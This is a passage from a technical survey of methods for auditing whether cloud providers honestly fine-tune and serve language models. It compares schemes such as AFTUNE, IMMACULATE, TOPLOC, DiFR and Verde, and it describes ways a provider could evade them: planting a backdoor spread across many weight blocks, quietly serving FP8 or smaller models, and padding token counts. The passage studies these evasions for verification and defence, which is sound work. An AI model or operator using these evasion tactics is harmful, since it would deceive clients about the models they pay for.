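Replaying the lowest block is a good defense against poisoned examples. But a provider could also plant a backdoor by changing the weights of a middle layer directly, or by leaving the examples alone and altering the desired answers, which enter at the top of the stack. Replaying the lowest block would not reveal either change. To rule out all such tampering, the client would have to check every block, which would take nearly 12 days of enclave time for the large job.

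Jin and colleagues also rely on deterrence. The provider does not know in advance which blocks the client will check, and they argue that a single detected fraud would permanently destroy trust in the provider. This gives a large company a strong reason not to make cheating its policy, but it is less likely to stop a dishonest employee, who has much less to lose from the company's disgrace.

A change can also be too small for the replay to detect. Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest changes to a model's weights that would plant a backdoor or produce a chosen wrong answer. Even when the attack had to work on only one example, these changes were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences between the GPU and the enclave. A tolerance set between the two would accept honest work and still expose these attacks.

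But this compares an entire attack with the rounding error in a single block. A provider could try to spread the change over many step blocks and stay within the tolerance in each. The large job has more than 2,300 step blocks, enough for an attack that needs a total change of a thousand times the tolerance. Later training might undo part of the change, so only an experiment could show whether this works.

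All of this depends on a small tolerance, which some hardware makes difficult. For one type of image-recognition network, Nguyen and colleagues had to set tolerances as high as 0.84 because the GPU did not give the same result each time. On their scale, an error of 1 means that the training in a segment never happened. One faked run passed even though the check replayed a segment in which the researchers had really computed only 35 of the 50 steps. The same checks wrongly failed about 3% of honest runs of that network. If honest providers sometimes fail, a single failed check is weaker proof of fraud than the deterrence argument assumes. However, these networks had at most 500,000 weights, and Jin and colleagues found much smaller errors in the far larger models they tested.

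### The precision needed to check answers

AFTUNE can also audit a finished model's answers. It treats each request as a single step and records the activations at some of the layer boundaries. Recording made the language models' responses 4–15% slower. A request to Llama took 341 milliseconds without recording and 355 milliseconds with recording in blocks of four layers. The recorded data took up 0.84 MB, and a client could check a block in 12.5 seconds. Requests this quick involve little text, and the stored data grow with the number of tokens, so a reasoning model that writes thousands of hidden tokens would leave far more.

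Rounding is a greater problem here than in training. Language models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Jin and colleagues looked for the smallest adjustments to a model's activations that would change its output. In many cases these were about as large as the ordinary rounding differences between two machines using bfloat16, or smaller, so no tolerance can separate the two.

With 32-bit numbers (float32), the rounding differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and every attack stood out clearly. Jin and colleagues therefore conclude that clients need at least float32 to verify answers. They add that standard GPUs support it, so providers would not need special equipment.

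A provider that switched to float32 would still give up a large saving, because it would need more chips to serve the same number of clients. Using 32 bits instead of 16 doubles the memory a model needs, from about 16 GB to 32 GB for one with eight billion weights. Commercial services have been moving towards fewer bits. Asad and Grunseid chose models and formats typical of production for their tests, and all of them used 16 bits or fewer.

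The 4–15% slowdown apparently does not include this overhead. Jin and colleagues used bfloat16 by default and mention no other format for the speed test, so they seem to have measured speed in a format they consider too imprecise for verification. Of all the results, this one most weakens the claim that providers can audit their services cheaply with what they already have. It affects only serving, because they found bfloat16 precise enough for fine-tuning.

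### From a research machine to a commercial cloud

The largest model in the experiments has about 14 billion weights. Commercial models can be many times larger, and providers spread their training over many chips, often on several machines. Jin and colleagues argue that AFTUNE is designed for this situation, because an enclave never has to hold more than one block. The provider can make the blocks smaller as the layers grow, as long as the largest array of weights fits in the enclave, and Jin and colleagues know of no model whose largest array would not fit. This answers the question of memory but leaves open how much time a provider would lose if hundreds of chips had to hash their results and write them to storage at the same moment.

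The published tests of serving measure only the delay for individual requests. They do not measure how many fewer clients a busy server could handle with recording on, which a provider would need to know to set a price.

One part of the original claim about today's clouds is well supported. Google Cloud and AWS both offer the confidential hardware AFTUNE relies on, and the provider does not need to change its training chips. But AFTUNE offers no confidentiality, because it trains and serves models on ordinary GPUs, where the operator can read the client's data.

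The client also has to trust the enclave, because a provider that broke into it could make a false block pass the check. Jin and colleagues leave such attacks out of their analysis and note that every system based on confidential hardware has the same weakness. AFTUNE is less exposed than most because the enclave takes no part in the original work. The client already holds the hashes, so a flaw discovered later in the enclave cannot change them. As long as the provider has kept the record or can reproduce it, the client can ask for the same blocks to be checked again in a repaired enclave.

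## Auditing a few thousand requests a day: IMMACULATE

AFTUNE works less well for finished models than for fine-tuning because most services run models in bfloat16 (BF16), where ordinary rounding errors can be as large as the changes caused by tampering. IMMACULATE, a 2026 system for auditing hosted models, tolerates these errors. An auditor measures how much the provider's results differ from those of the full-precision model and judges the pattern across thousands of requests.

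Guo, Qu and colleagues designed IMMACULATE to catch cheating for profit, which pays only if the provider does it often. Their test case is a provider that cheats on a tenth of its requests. The design offers little protection against a dishonest employee who tampers with a single client's answers.

### How an audit works

The provider first commits to the full-precision model by publishing its hash, then serves clients with its ordinary BF16 copy.

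Each time the model picks a token, the provider records the logits, which are the scores the model gives to the possible next tokens. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and for these models the provider also records the scores used to choose those sub-networks. The client receives the answer, the token count, and a hash of this record and of the random seed used to pick tokens.

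The auditor sends prompts while posing as an ordinary customer. Once it has an answer and the hash, it reveals itself and demands a proof. The provider must rerun the request on the committed full-precision model, using a method that prevents it from falsifying the result. The rerun follows the recorded choices even where the full-precision model would have produced a different word. Otherwise the two texts would diverge from that word on, and the rest could not be compared.

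At each choice, the rerun measures the distance between the recorded logits and the full-precision ones. It also checks that the recorded logits lead to the answer and token count the client received. The auditor sees only the distribution of these distances, which Guo and colleagues call the logit distance distribution. Their main measure is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the record gives "Paris" 60% and "Lyon" 40%, and the full-precision model gives them 70% and 30%, the distance is 0.1.

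Each token can have more than 100,000 logits, so the provider may record only which 20 tokens scored highest. The proof then measures the distance as the smallest change to the full-precision scores that would put those tokens on top. Suppose the provider records A and C as the top two, but the full-precision scores are 5.0 for A, 4.9 for B and 4.8 for C. Raising C by 0.1 brings it level with B, so the distance is 0.1.

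Guo and colleagues estimate that even the largest open models need only about 1 KB of records per token. At 1,000 tokens per request, a service handling 300 million requests a day would still record about 300 TB daily, but could delete the data once the audit period ended.

### Telling BF16 from FP8

Guo and colleagues tested four open models on mathematics problems and factual questions. They counted running a model in BF16 as honest and running it in the 8-bit format FP8 as cheating. For the two models without sub-networks, they also tried replacing Llama 3 70B with the 8-billion-parameter version and Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-14B.

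The table shows how often the distance at a single choice exceeded 0.1.

| Model | Honest BF16 | FP8 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | not tested |

FP8 made large distances between 28 and 240 times as common. This is a much clearer signal than the text of the answers provides.

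But a provider can mix honest and dishonest answers, so the auditor needs a verdict on each request. IMMACULATE flags a request if too many of its choices have a large distance. To help set the thresholds for "too many" and "large", the provider first runs its normal model and the forbidden FP8-quantized version on agreed prompts inside an enclave. The auditor then looks for thresholds that flag at least 5% of the FP8 requests and as few honest ones as possible.

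The test therefore misses most FP8 requests by design. The next table shows the share of dishonest requests it flagged, which varied by question type, and the cost to the provider.

| Model | FP8 requests flagged | Substituted requests flagged | Throughput lost | Proof time, relative to answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 5.3–9.7% | 42–99% | 0.3% | 400× |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.3–3.6% | 96–97% | 0.3% | 400× |
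| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.0–5.0% | not tested | 0.9% | 900× |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3.0–10.3% | not tested | 1.0% | 800× |

Recording reduces a busy server's throughput by at most 1%. There is no such figure for AFTUNE. Producing a proof takes much more computation than recording, but the provider has to do it only for audited requests.

### Three thousand audits a day

Guo and colleagues propose auditing about 3,000 requests a day and failing the provider if four or more are flagged. They estimate that the test flags at most 1 in 100,000 honestly served requests. An honest provider would then get at most 0.03 flags a day on average, and its chance of failing on a given day would be less than 1 in 10 million.

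Now suppose a provider uses FP8 for a tenth of its requests. In the worst case measured, the test flags 1.3% of those, so each audit has a chance of about 0.1 × 0.013, or roughly 1 in 1,000, of producing a flag. That gives an average of three flags a day. The chance of at least four is

1 − e⁻³ × (1 + 3 + 3²/2 + 3³/6) ≈ 0.35

Guo and colleagues round this down to 0.3. The provider has about a 95% chance of failing at least once within a week and about a two-in-a-million chance of passing every day for a month.

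Detecting model substitution takes far fewer audits. The lowest rate at which the test flagged substituted requests was 42%. At that rate, 200 audits of a provider that substitutes the model in a tenth of requests have a 97% chance of producing at least four flags.

These results depend heavily on the provider using FP8 for a tenth of its requests. A provider that used it for only 1% would have about a 2% chance of failing in a month. It would save only a tenth as much, but that could still be a lot of money for a very large company. If the auditor added up flags over the whole month's 90,000 audits and set a limit of seven, it would catch this provider about 90% of the time and fail an honest one about once in 200,000 months.

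### An error rate nobody has observed

All these figures assume that the test flags at most one honest request in 100,000. Guo and colleagues tested only thousands of honest requests, so the fact that none was flagged is weak evidence for such a low rate. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no flags in 3,000 honest requests. At that rate, an honest provider would average three false flags a day, as many flags as the FP8 cheater in the calculation above.

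Guo and colleagues estimated the rate using extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the most extreme results observed and extends it to rarer ones. Engineers use the same method to estimate the height of a thousand-year flood from a century of records. With the standard thresholds, the estimates for the four models ranged from 1 in 100 million to 4 in a million. With stricter or looser thresholds, the estimate for Qwen3-32B ranged from 2 in 100 million to 6 in 100,000.

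These estimates leave a comfortable margin if the curve is right. But the honest results came from mathematics and trivia questions, and the curve may not hold for long coding sessions or after a change in the serving software. A trial with a provider known to be honest could settle whether it does. About 300,000 audits without a false flag would support a false-flag rate of 1 in 100,000. At 3,000 audits a day, that would take 100 days.

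### What the audits cost a smaller provider

Guo and colleagues call the cost of proofs negligible because they assume that the auditor checks fewer than one request in 100,000. As with any spot check, though, a small service needs as many audits as a large one. The cost of the audits relative to serving clients is therefore

(audits per day ÷ requests per day) × proof cost per request

where the last term is measured in ordinary requests, 400 to 900 in these experiments. For 3,000 audits to be one request in 100,000, the provider must handle 300 million requests a day.

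| Requests per day | Share audited | Extra computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 0.001% | 0.4–0.9% |
| 30 million | 0.01% | 4–9% |
| 3 million | 0.1% | 40–90% |
| 1 million | 0.3% | 120–270% |

A provider with a million requests a day would spend more time proving its answers than producing them. The percentage increase in cost would be smaller than the increase in time, because the proofs run on CPUs, which are cheaper than the GPUs that produce the answers. If CPU time cost a tenth as much as GPU time, the proofs would still add 12–27% to the cost of producing the answers.

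Few companies are likely to reach 300 million requests a day. OpenRouter reports handling 25 trillion tokens a week through more than 70 providers, according to *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). At 10,000 tokens per request, that would be about 360 million requests a day for the whole marketplace. If 70 providers split these evenly, each would handle about five million, and 3,000 daily audits would add roughly a quarter to a half to each provider's computing time.

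The same problem arises within a large company that offers many models. A provider could cheat on just one model that receives 1% of its traffic, and an auditor sampling from all requests would seldom check that model. To cover every model equally well, the auditor would need about 3,000 audits per model each day.

A small provider's clients could accept a weaker guarantee. If they cared only about outright substitution, 200 audits would add about 8% to the computing time of a provider with a million requests.

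### Fewer audits and larger penalties

An auditor can also check less often if the penalty for being caught is large enough. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, give the condition for deterring a provider that cares only about money:

chance of an audit × chance that it detects cheating × penalty > gain from cheating

If the auditor checks one request in 100,000 and detects FP8 1.3% of the time, the penalty for a single flag deters cheating only if it exceeds the savings on 7.7 million requests. That is less than 3% of what a provider with 300 million requests a day could save in a day by cheating constantly, but more than a week's savings for a provider with one million.

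Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, describe a way to collect such a penalty. In their network, strangers sell computing on their own chips, and the network holds back each seller's pay for a week. A seller caught cheating loses all of it. Busy sellers have more pay at stake, so the number of audits each one needs stays the same however much work it does:

audits per day ≥ g ÷ (d × W)

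Here g is the gain from cheating as a share of the price, d is the chance that an audit detects cheating, and W is the number of days of pay withheld. Lin and Zhang cautiously set g to 1, as if cheating saved the whole price. With a 90% chance of detection and a safety factor of two, one audit every three days is enough.

At IMMACULATE's worst detection rate of 1.3%, the same formula gives about 22 audits a day. Proofs would then add only 0.9–2% to the computing time of a provider with a million requests. If the provider used FP8 for a tenth of its requests, it would be caught about every 35 days and lose a week's revenue each time, which is a fifth of its income and far more than it could save.

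This arrangement deters cheating but gives clients much less evidence that a particular provider is honest, since a cheating provider could easily go a month without a flag. Someone also has to hold the money. Clients who pay in arrears already hold it for a while, but their contracts would have to let them keep it after a single flag.

False flags become more serious when one of them costs a week's revenue. Lin and Zhang show that the scheme can work only if

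f ÷ d ≤ ε ÷ g

where f is the chance of flagging an honest request and ε is the share of income an honest provider will accept losing by mistake. Holding pay for longer or handling more requests does not help. If ε is 1% and g is 1, IMMACULATE passes easily with its estimated f of 1 in 100,000, because f ÷ d is about 0.08%. With an f of 1 in 1,000 it would be 7.7%, and no honest provider would agree to take part.

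The penalty should also take the whole deposit at once. In *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) studied networks that take only part of the deposit each time they catch a provider cheating. If each fine is 20% of what remains, a $100 deposit falls to $80 and then $64, so the fines shrink while the savings from cheating continue. Shang, Yu and Chen calculated that providers on three such networks could earn 1.5–8% more by cheating than by working honestly, even though each network's penalty looked large enough to deter a single offence.

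Guo and colleagues describe no deposit or fine, so a provider that fails an IMMACULATE audit mainly loses its reputation. That loss matters more to an established cloud company than to an unofficial reseller. Of the 17 resellers identified in *Real Money, Fake Models*, four had closed by the time the study appeared.

### Keeping the auditor anonymous

As in outside testing, the provider must not be able to recognise the auditor. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore requires prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

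IMMACULATE makes anonymity harder to keep because the auditor reveals itself after each answer. The provider then knows which account sent the request and can serve that account honestly from then on. An auditor making 90,000 checks a month would need a steady supply of new accounts with believable payment details and habits, or would have to send many requests from each account before revealing any of them.

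Auditing real clients' requests would avoid this problem. In Lin and Zhang's network, the seller delivers an answer and signs a receipt, and a random number published afterwards determines whether the job is audited. *VeriLLM* (2025), also designed for networks of independent providers, draws its samples only after the providers have committed to their results. IMMACULATE could do the same, since the provider already commits to a record of every answer. But the provider would have to keep clients' prompts until the draw, and some clients would object. Lin and Zhang propose restricting access to the stored prompts, deleting them after the audit period and telling users about the arrangement.

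A provider might also refuse to produce a proof when it knows the answer was dishonest. Lim and Yong point out that commitments cannot prevent this, so an audit contract needs a separate rule for refusals. If the penalty for refusing is smaller than the penalty for being flagged, a dishonest provider will always refuse.

### Counting tokens

Guo and colleagues argue that IMMACULATE can also catch inflated token counts, but they did not test this. They treat inflation as a form of model substitution, because a provider that adds fake tokens is in effect running a different model that performs extra steps that change nothing.

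The argument is sound for crude fraud. If the provider reports a higher number, the count will not match the recorded choices and the proof will fail. If it also adds fake choices to the record, the full-precision model will usually give those tokens very different scores. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fooled three earlier methods of auditing token counts, largely because those methods relied on evidence the provider could invent. The paper concluded that a count has to be tied to the computation itself, and IMMACULATE does this.

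However, the formal argument shows only that padding changes the model, not how often the test would detect it. IMMACULATE flags a request only when the share of unusual choices passes a threshold, which is high enough that most FP8 requests are not flagged. A provider that knows the threshold could stay below it by adding a little padding to every answer, and even 1% would bring in worthwhile revenue at a large enough sales volume.

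A provider can also make the genuine model write more. Chen and colleagues used methods such as hidden instructions and fine-tuning to make four open models produce more than ten times as much text with little loss of accuracy. Of the 15 commercial services they tested, seven behaved as if their providers were doing something similar. IMMACULATE should expose a hidden instruction added after the commitment, because the full-precision model would be working from a different prompt. But if the provider trained the model to be wordy before committing to it, every token would be genuine and the audit would pass.

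### The enclave in the prototype

IMMACULATE requires the auditor to trust an enclave, although the paper's abstract says that the system detects cheating "without trusted hardware". The prototype ran its proofs inside an Intel CPU enclave, and the provider needs an enclave to help set the thresholds. The hardware requirement is still modest, because the GPUs that serve clients can be ordinary ones.

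Guo and colleagues' protocol would also accept a cryptographic proof in place of the enclave, but this would cost much more with current methods. Lim and Yong produced a partial proof for one short request to Llama 2 70B on a machine with 2 TB of memory. It covered five of the model's 163 parts, and a single false part had a 1.9% chance of being among those checked at random. The proof took 13.9 hours, nearly all of it spent running the model in the integer arithmetic the proof requires. At that speed, 3,000 audits a day would occupy more than 1,700 such machines. The software is an early prototype, so these times may fall considerably.

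Precision could be a harder problem. Lim and Yong compared the integer version of a small model, TinyLlama, with the ordinary version and found that the two versions' top tokens differed about 15% of the time. IMMACULATE has to detect much smaller differences. Even under FP8, the distance exceeded 0.1 at no more than 5.5% of choices. An auditor whose reference was as inaccurate as the integer TinyLlama probably couldn't tell BF16 from FP8.

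Neither kind of proof shows that the committed model is the one advertised. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) showed in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a provider can pad a small model with weights that do nothing, commit to it as a large one and still pass cryptographic checks. This works only if the weights are secret, because an auditor with access to public weights can compare the provider's hash with one made from the published files, or skip the provider's proof and run the model independently.

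## Checking open models by running them again

When a model's weights are public, an auditor can download them, run the same prompt and compare the results with the provider's. This is simpler than auditing a secret model under *IMMACULATE*, where only the provider can rerun the prompt and must prove that it did so honestly. It is also far cheaper, because checking an answer takes less computing than generating it. The main obstacle is numerical nondeterminism, which means that two honest runs rarely match exactly. The auditor can tolerate the small differences, or the provider can eliminate them by serving the model differently, which allows a stricter check but slows every request.

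### A fingerprint of the last layer

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a small fingerprint of the model's internal results with each answer. The fingerprint comes from the last layer's activations, which the model uses to score possible next tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 of these activations for each token. Once for the prompt and once every 32 tokens of the answer, the provider records the values and positions of the 128 largest activations, ignoring sign when ranking them.

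Large activations make a good fingerprint because rounding affects them least. A value near zero often results from two large numbers almost cancelling, so a tiny error in either one can change it completely. Ong and colleagues recomputed 2,000 answers and compared the activations' exponents, the part of a stored number that sets its rough size. The exponents matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations, but for only 91.5% of all 4,096.

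Storing each position with its value would take six bytes. To save space, the provider instead calculates a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, using whole-number arithmetic that wraps around to zero at a chosen number, called the modulus. The 128 coefficients take two bytes each, and the modulus takes two more. That makes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token, compared with 8,192 for the full set of activations. A service that produced a billion tokens a day would store about 8 GB a day.

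To check an answer, the auditor runs the model on the prompt and the answer together, finds the 128 largest activations and evaluates the provider's polynomial at their positions. If the provider was honest, the polynomial returns nearly the same values. At a position the provider did not record, it returns an arbitrary number, which usually counts as a mismatch. For a model running in bfloat16, the check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if, among the values whose exponents match, the mantissas (which range from 0 to 127) have a mean difference above 10 or a median difference above 8.

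Checking an answer is faster than generating it because the auditor already has the full text. A model generates tokens one at a time, and for each one the GPU fetches all the weights from memory but does little arithmetic with them. The auditor can process every token in a single pass, so the GPU fetches the weights once for the whole text. According to *DiFR*, GPUs often process three to five times as many tokens per second this way. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes how a group trained a reasoning model with computing power from untrusted contributors, reports TOPLOC checks up to 100 times faster than generation. The advantage is smaller on a busy commercial server, where many clients' requests already share each fetch.

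### What the fingerprint misses

Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on three models of eight to ten billion parameters, generating answers on one set-up and checking them on another. They varied the type and number of GPUs and the software for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. At most 28 of the 128 exponents differed in honest runs. Swapping one model for another changed at least 125, and adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67.

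The method made no mistakes in these tests. However, Ong and colleagues chose the pass marks after studying the same error statistics, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it would be on new data. The wide gap between 28 and 67 is more reassuring.

Subtler changes are harder to detect. FP8 results were so close to bfloat16 ones that Ong and colleagues doubt the method can reliably tell them apart unless the auditor uses the same hardware and attention software as the provider. They expect similar difficulty detecting small prompt edits or slight further training. A client might also search for unusually unstable prompts to make an honest provider fail the check, which would matter if failing cost the provider money.

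A more serious problem is that the fingerprint does not show which model generated the text. A provider could generate the answer with a small model, then run the large one over it once to produce a genuine fingerprint. Because the provider would run the large model in the same fast way as the auditor, this run would cost perhaps a third to a fifth as much as generating the answer with it. Cheating could therefore still save money, although *DiFR* suggests that it saves nothing because the provider must run the correct model anyway.

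### Sharing the random seed

Token-DiFR, one of two methods in *DiFR*, closes this gap by checking how the provider chose each token. vLLM and most other modern serving programs add a random number to each candidate's logit and pick the highest total. A starting value called the seed determines all the random numbers, so an auditor who knows the seed can regenerate them and predict the token. In the experiments, more than 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched the prediction.

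Where they differ, the auditor calculates

score = (ℓₐ + T·gₐ) − (ℓₚ + T·gₚ)

Here a is the token the auditor expected and p is the one the provider reported. For each token, ℓ is the logit in the auditor's run and g is the random number. T is the temperature. Suppose the totals are 5.3 for "tea", 5.2 for "coffee" and 2.5 for "soup". If the provider reports "coffee", the score is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it reports "soup", the score is 2.8, which is much more suspicious. The auditor caps extreme scores, averages them over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs. Text from a smaller model would get high scores because the seed leaves the provider almost no choice of words.

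The provider doesn't need to record anything extra, because the auditor uses the answer as evidence. With 300 tokens, a 4-bit copy scored worse than an honest model more than 99.9% of the time. Detecting 8-bit copies, which the text-based tests mostly missed, took a few thousand tokens. The method was weakest for Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest runs came from a mixture of hardware. Even 10,000 tokens were not enough to reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, although an auditor with the same hardware and software as the provider could detect it with a few thousand.

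The other method, Activation-DiFR, is a more compact version of TOPLOC. It compresses the activations by multiplying them by a random matrix that the provider and auditor share. It detected 4-bit copies from two tokens and needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy, but it has the same weakness against text from another model.

Token-DiFR requires the provider to let clients set the seed and to disclose how it picks tokens. *DiFR* does not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. To make that output checkable, the provider would have to record what happened to each token.

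Sampling at temperature zero has no randomness, so a client can run the test without the provider's help. In November 2025 *DiFR* tested five companies hosting Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts each. Groq's answers were close to the bfloat16 reference, and SiliconFlow's resembled the 8-bit version it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further from the reference, although Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest provider could pass the test by running the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero.

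### Rechecking one request in a hundred

The computing needed for these checks, as a share of what the provider uses to generate answers, is

share of requests rechecked ÷ speed of checking relative to generating

If checking a response is three to five times as fast as generating it, rechecking 1% of requests takes 0.2–0.33% of the provider's computing. A provider with 1,000 GPUs would need two or three more, or a tenth of a GPU at the best speed in *INTELLECT-2*. For a provider with a million requests a day, 3,000 rechecks would add 0.06–0.1% to its computing, far less than 3,000 IMMACULATE proofs would.

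A 1% sample of a million requests, or 10,000 answers, would also be large enough to catch a provider that cheats only occasionally. If the provider uses an 8-bit copy for a tenth of its requests, the average Token-DiFR score shifts only a tenth as much, so the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many tokens. The 5,000 to 10,000 tokens that *DiFR* recommends would become 500,000 to a million, or at most 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each.

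Because the weights are public, clients can rerun the model themselves or pay someone else to do it. They can choose which of their past requests to check without the provider ever learning which ones, so they don't need the steady supply of anonymous accounts that IMMACULATE requires.

Most of TOPLOC's computation goes into making the fingerprints. For Llama 2 13B, Ong and colleagues measured 0.26 milliseconds per token to make a fingerprint and 81 milliseconds to check an answer. At those speeds, fingerprinting 100 answers of 500 tokens each takes 13 seconds, and checking one of them takes less than 0.1 seconds.

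### Why a busy server changes the answer

An auditor would not need pass marks or averages if the provider's results were exactly repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows how far ordinary services are from this. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

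Thinking Machines Lab found that a GPU running a language model normally gives the same result every time for the same batch of requests, so differences between runs are not usually caused by the unpredictable order in which its cores finish their work, as people often assume. They arise because the size of the batch depends on how many other clients are using the service. When a batch is too small to keep every core busy, the software splits each list of numbers between several cores and combines their subtotals, instead of having one core add up the whole list. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. An auditor cannot see how busy the server was, so it cannot reproduce the result exactly.

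Server load can change a model's final answers. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, and its final answer changed on 33 of them.

### The price of exact repeatability

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman then matched. SGLang, another open-source serving program, adopted these batch-invariant kernels the same month, though LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) recommended them mainly for debugging. vLLM later added a similar mode.

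These kernels are slow because they do not use optimisations that suit particular batch sizes. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 63% drop in the speed of matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's computation. It also found that when just one client requested a repeatable answer, the throughput of the whole batch fell by 56%.

Systems from the second half of 2026 keep the fast kernels. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed size and achieves 15–324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of each batch. Detent finds the few values that control when the serving program switches between kernels as the load varies, and holds them constant. Many fast kernels are already consistent, and results change mostly because of this switching.

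| Measured by | Serving method | Time relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | vLLM with batch-invariant kernels | 1.6× |
| LMSYS, September 2025 | SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.34× on average |
| *BlockLock*, November 2026 | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | more than 2× |
| *BlockLock*, November 2026 | vLLM with fixed batch shapes | 1.05–1.07× |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.59–6.34× |
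| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 2.83–10.3× |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Detent | 1.01–1.22× |

The sources used different models, machines and workloads, so only rows from the same source are directly comparable. The highest figures come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. When Xin and colleagues kept each system within its capacity, the built-in modes still took at least twice as long as Detent in the cases they reported. Detent was 8–11% slower than normal serving on average.

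That average depends on tuning Detent for the expected traffic. With settings meant for another kind of traffic, one model took more than four times as long. A common form of FP8 also doesn't work with Detent, because it scales each number according to the rest of the batch. Both built-in modes gave inconsistent logits when *Vosti* (2026) varied how the server divided long prompts and reused stored computation, as well as the batch size.

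If runs were exactly repeatable, an auditor could treat a single wrong bit as evidence. But the auditor would need the same software, settings, and kind and number of GPUs as the provider. Hawkeye, a 2026 system cited in *ReplayAudit* (2026), may eventually relax the GPU requirement, since it exactly reproduces Nvidia GPUs' matrix multiplication on a CPU.

A provider is unlikely to accept an 8–11% slowdown on every request just for audits, when Token-DiFR adds no overhead to serving, but it may accept one to keep reinforcement learning stable. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it has generated, and training can fail if the training software calculates slightly different probabilities from the serving software. Xin and colleagues saw one such run collapse with ordinary software and stay stable with Detent. *Vosti* notes that DeepSeek-V4's training system already uses batch-invariant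 kernels. A company that had built repeatable serving for training could also offer it to clients who wanted audits.

### Two providers and a referee

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a scheme developed at the company Gensyn, uses exact repeatability to settle disputes between providers. A client gives the same job to at least two providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee finds out who is wrong. The client can be the referee, even if its computer is far too small to run the model. The client is certain to get the correct result if at least one provider is honest.

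Suppose the providers disagree about a fine-tuning job of 8,000 steps. Each has saved its work every 400 steps and sends the referee 20 hashes. The referee finds the first hash that differs, and the providers repeat the 400 steps leading up to it, hashing every 20th step. They then repeat 20 steps and hash each one, which reveals the step where their results diverged. Finally, they repeat that step and hash the inputs and outputs of every operation in it. The referee carries out the first disputed operation to see which provider got it right. In total, each provider repeats 421 steps, about 5% of the job. A dispute over a model's answer works the same way but starts from a single run of the model.

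This works only if honest providers with different GPUs get identical results. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that performs additions in the same order on every machine. It made Llama 8B take 98% longer to answer and 126% longer to fine-tune with LoRA on an A100 GPU. A 1-billion-parameter Llama took 58% longer to answer on an A100 and 218% longer on a T4, a GPU with much less memory. RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU, so most commercial services can't use it as they now run.

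Two providers using RepOps for Llama 8B would together do almost four times the work of one ordinary 32-bit run. A client could save most of the cost of the second provider by sending it only a random sample of requests. The first provider would still have to use RepOps for every request, because it could not know which ones the client had also sent to the second.

The guarantee also disappears if the providers collude, because a false answer that both return never reaches the referee. Arun and colleagues say the scheme needs a large pool of providers that are unlikely to cooperate or to share a fault, such as a problem at a data centre that several of them rent. Many companies host the popular open models, so a client could find several candidates, but they would all have to agree to run the same weights with the same reproducible software.

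## Proving every answer with zero-knowledge proofs

The provider attaches a zero-knowledge proof to its answer, and anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer without learning the model's weights, which an auditor would need to rerun the model. Unlike Verde, this works even if no provider is honest, and the auditor doesn't have to trust a chip maker. However, the best systems of late 2026 require the provider to use roughly 40 to 90 times as much computing to prove a piece of work as to do it.

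### Turning a model into equations

The provider first writes the model's computation as equations. If a step multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results to get y, the equation is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − y = 0

A large model needs billions of these equations. The provider commits to every number in them, including intermediate results, and must then show that the numbers satisfy the equations.

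Most provers for large models use a method called sumcheck, which lets an auditor check a huge sum by looking at very few numbers. Suppose the provider has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. It gives the totals of the two halves, 8 and 9, and the auditor confirms that 8 + 9 = 17. The auditor then picks a random number r, say 4, and the provider merges the halves using the rule

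first + r × (second − first)

The four numbers become two: 3 + 4 × (2 − 3) = −1 and 5 + 4 × (7 − 5) = 13. The auditor applies the same rule to the totals and gets 8 + 4 × (9 − 8) = 12, which matches the sum of −1 and 13. Another round leaves a single number, which the auditor checks against the commitment.

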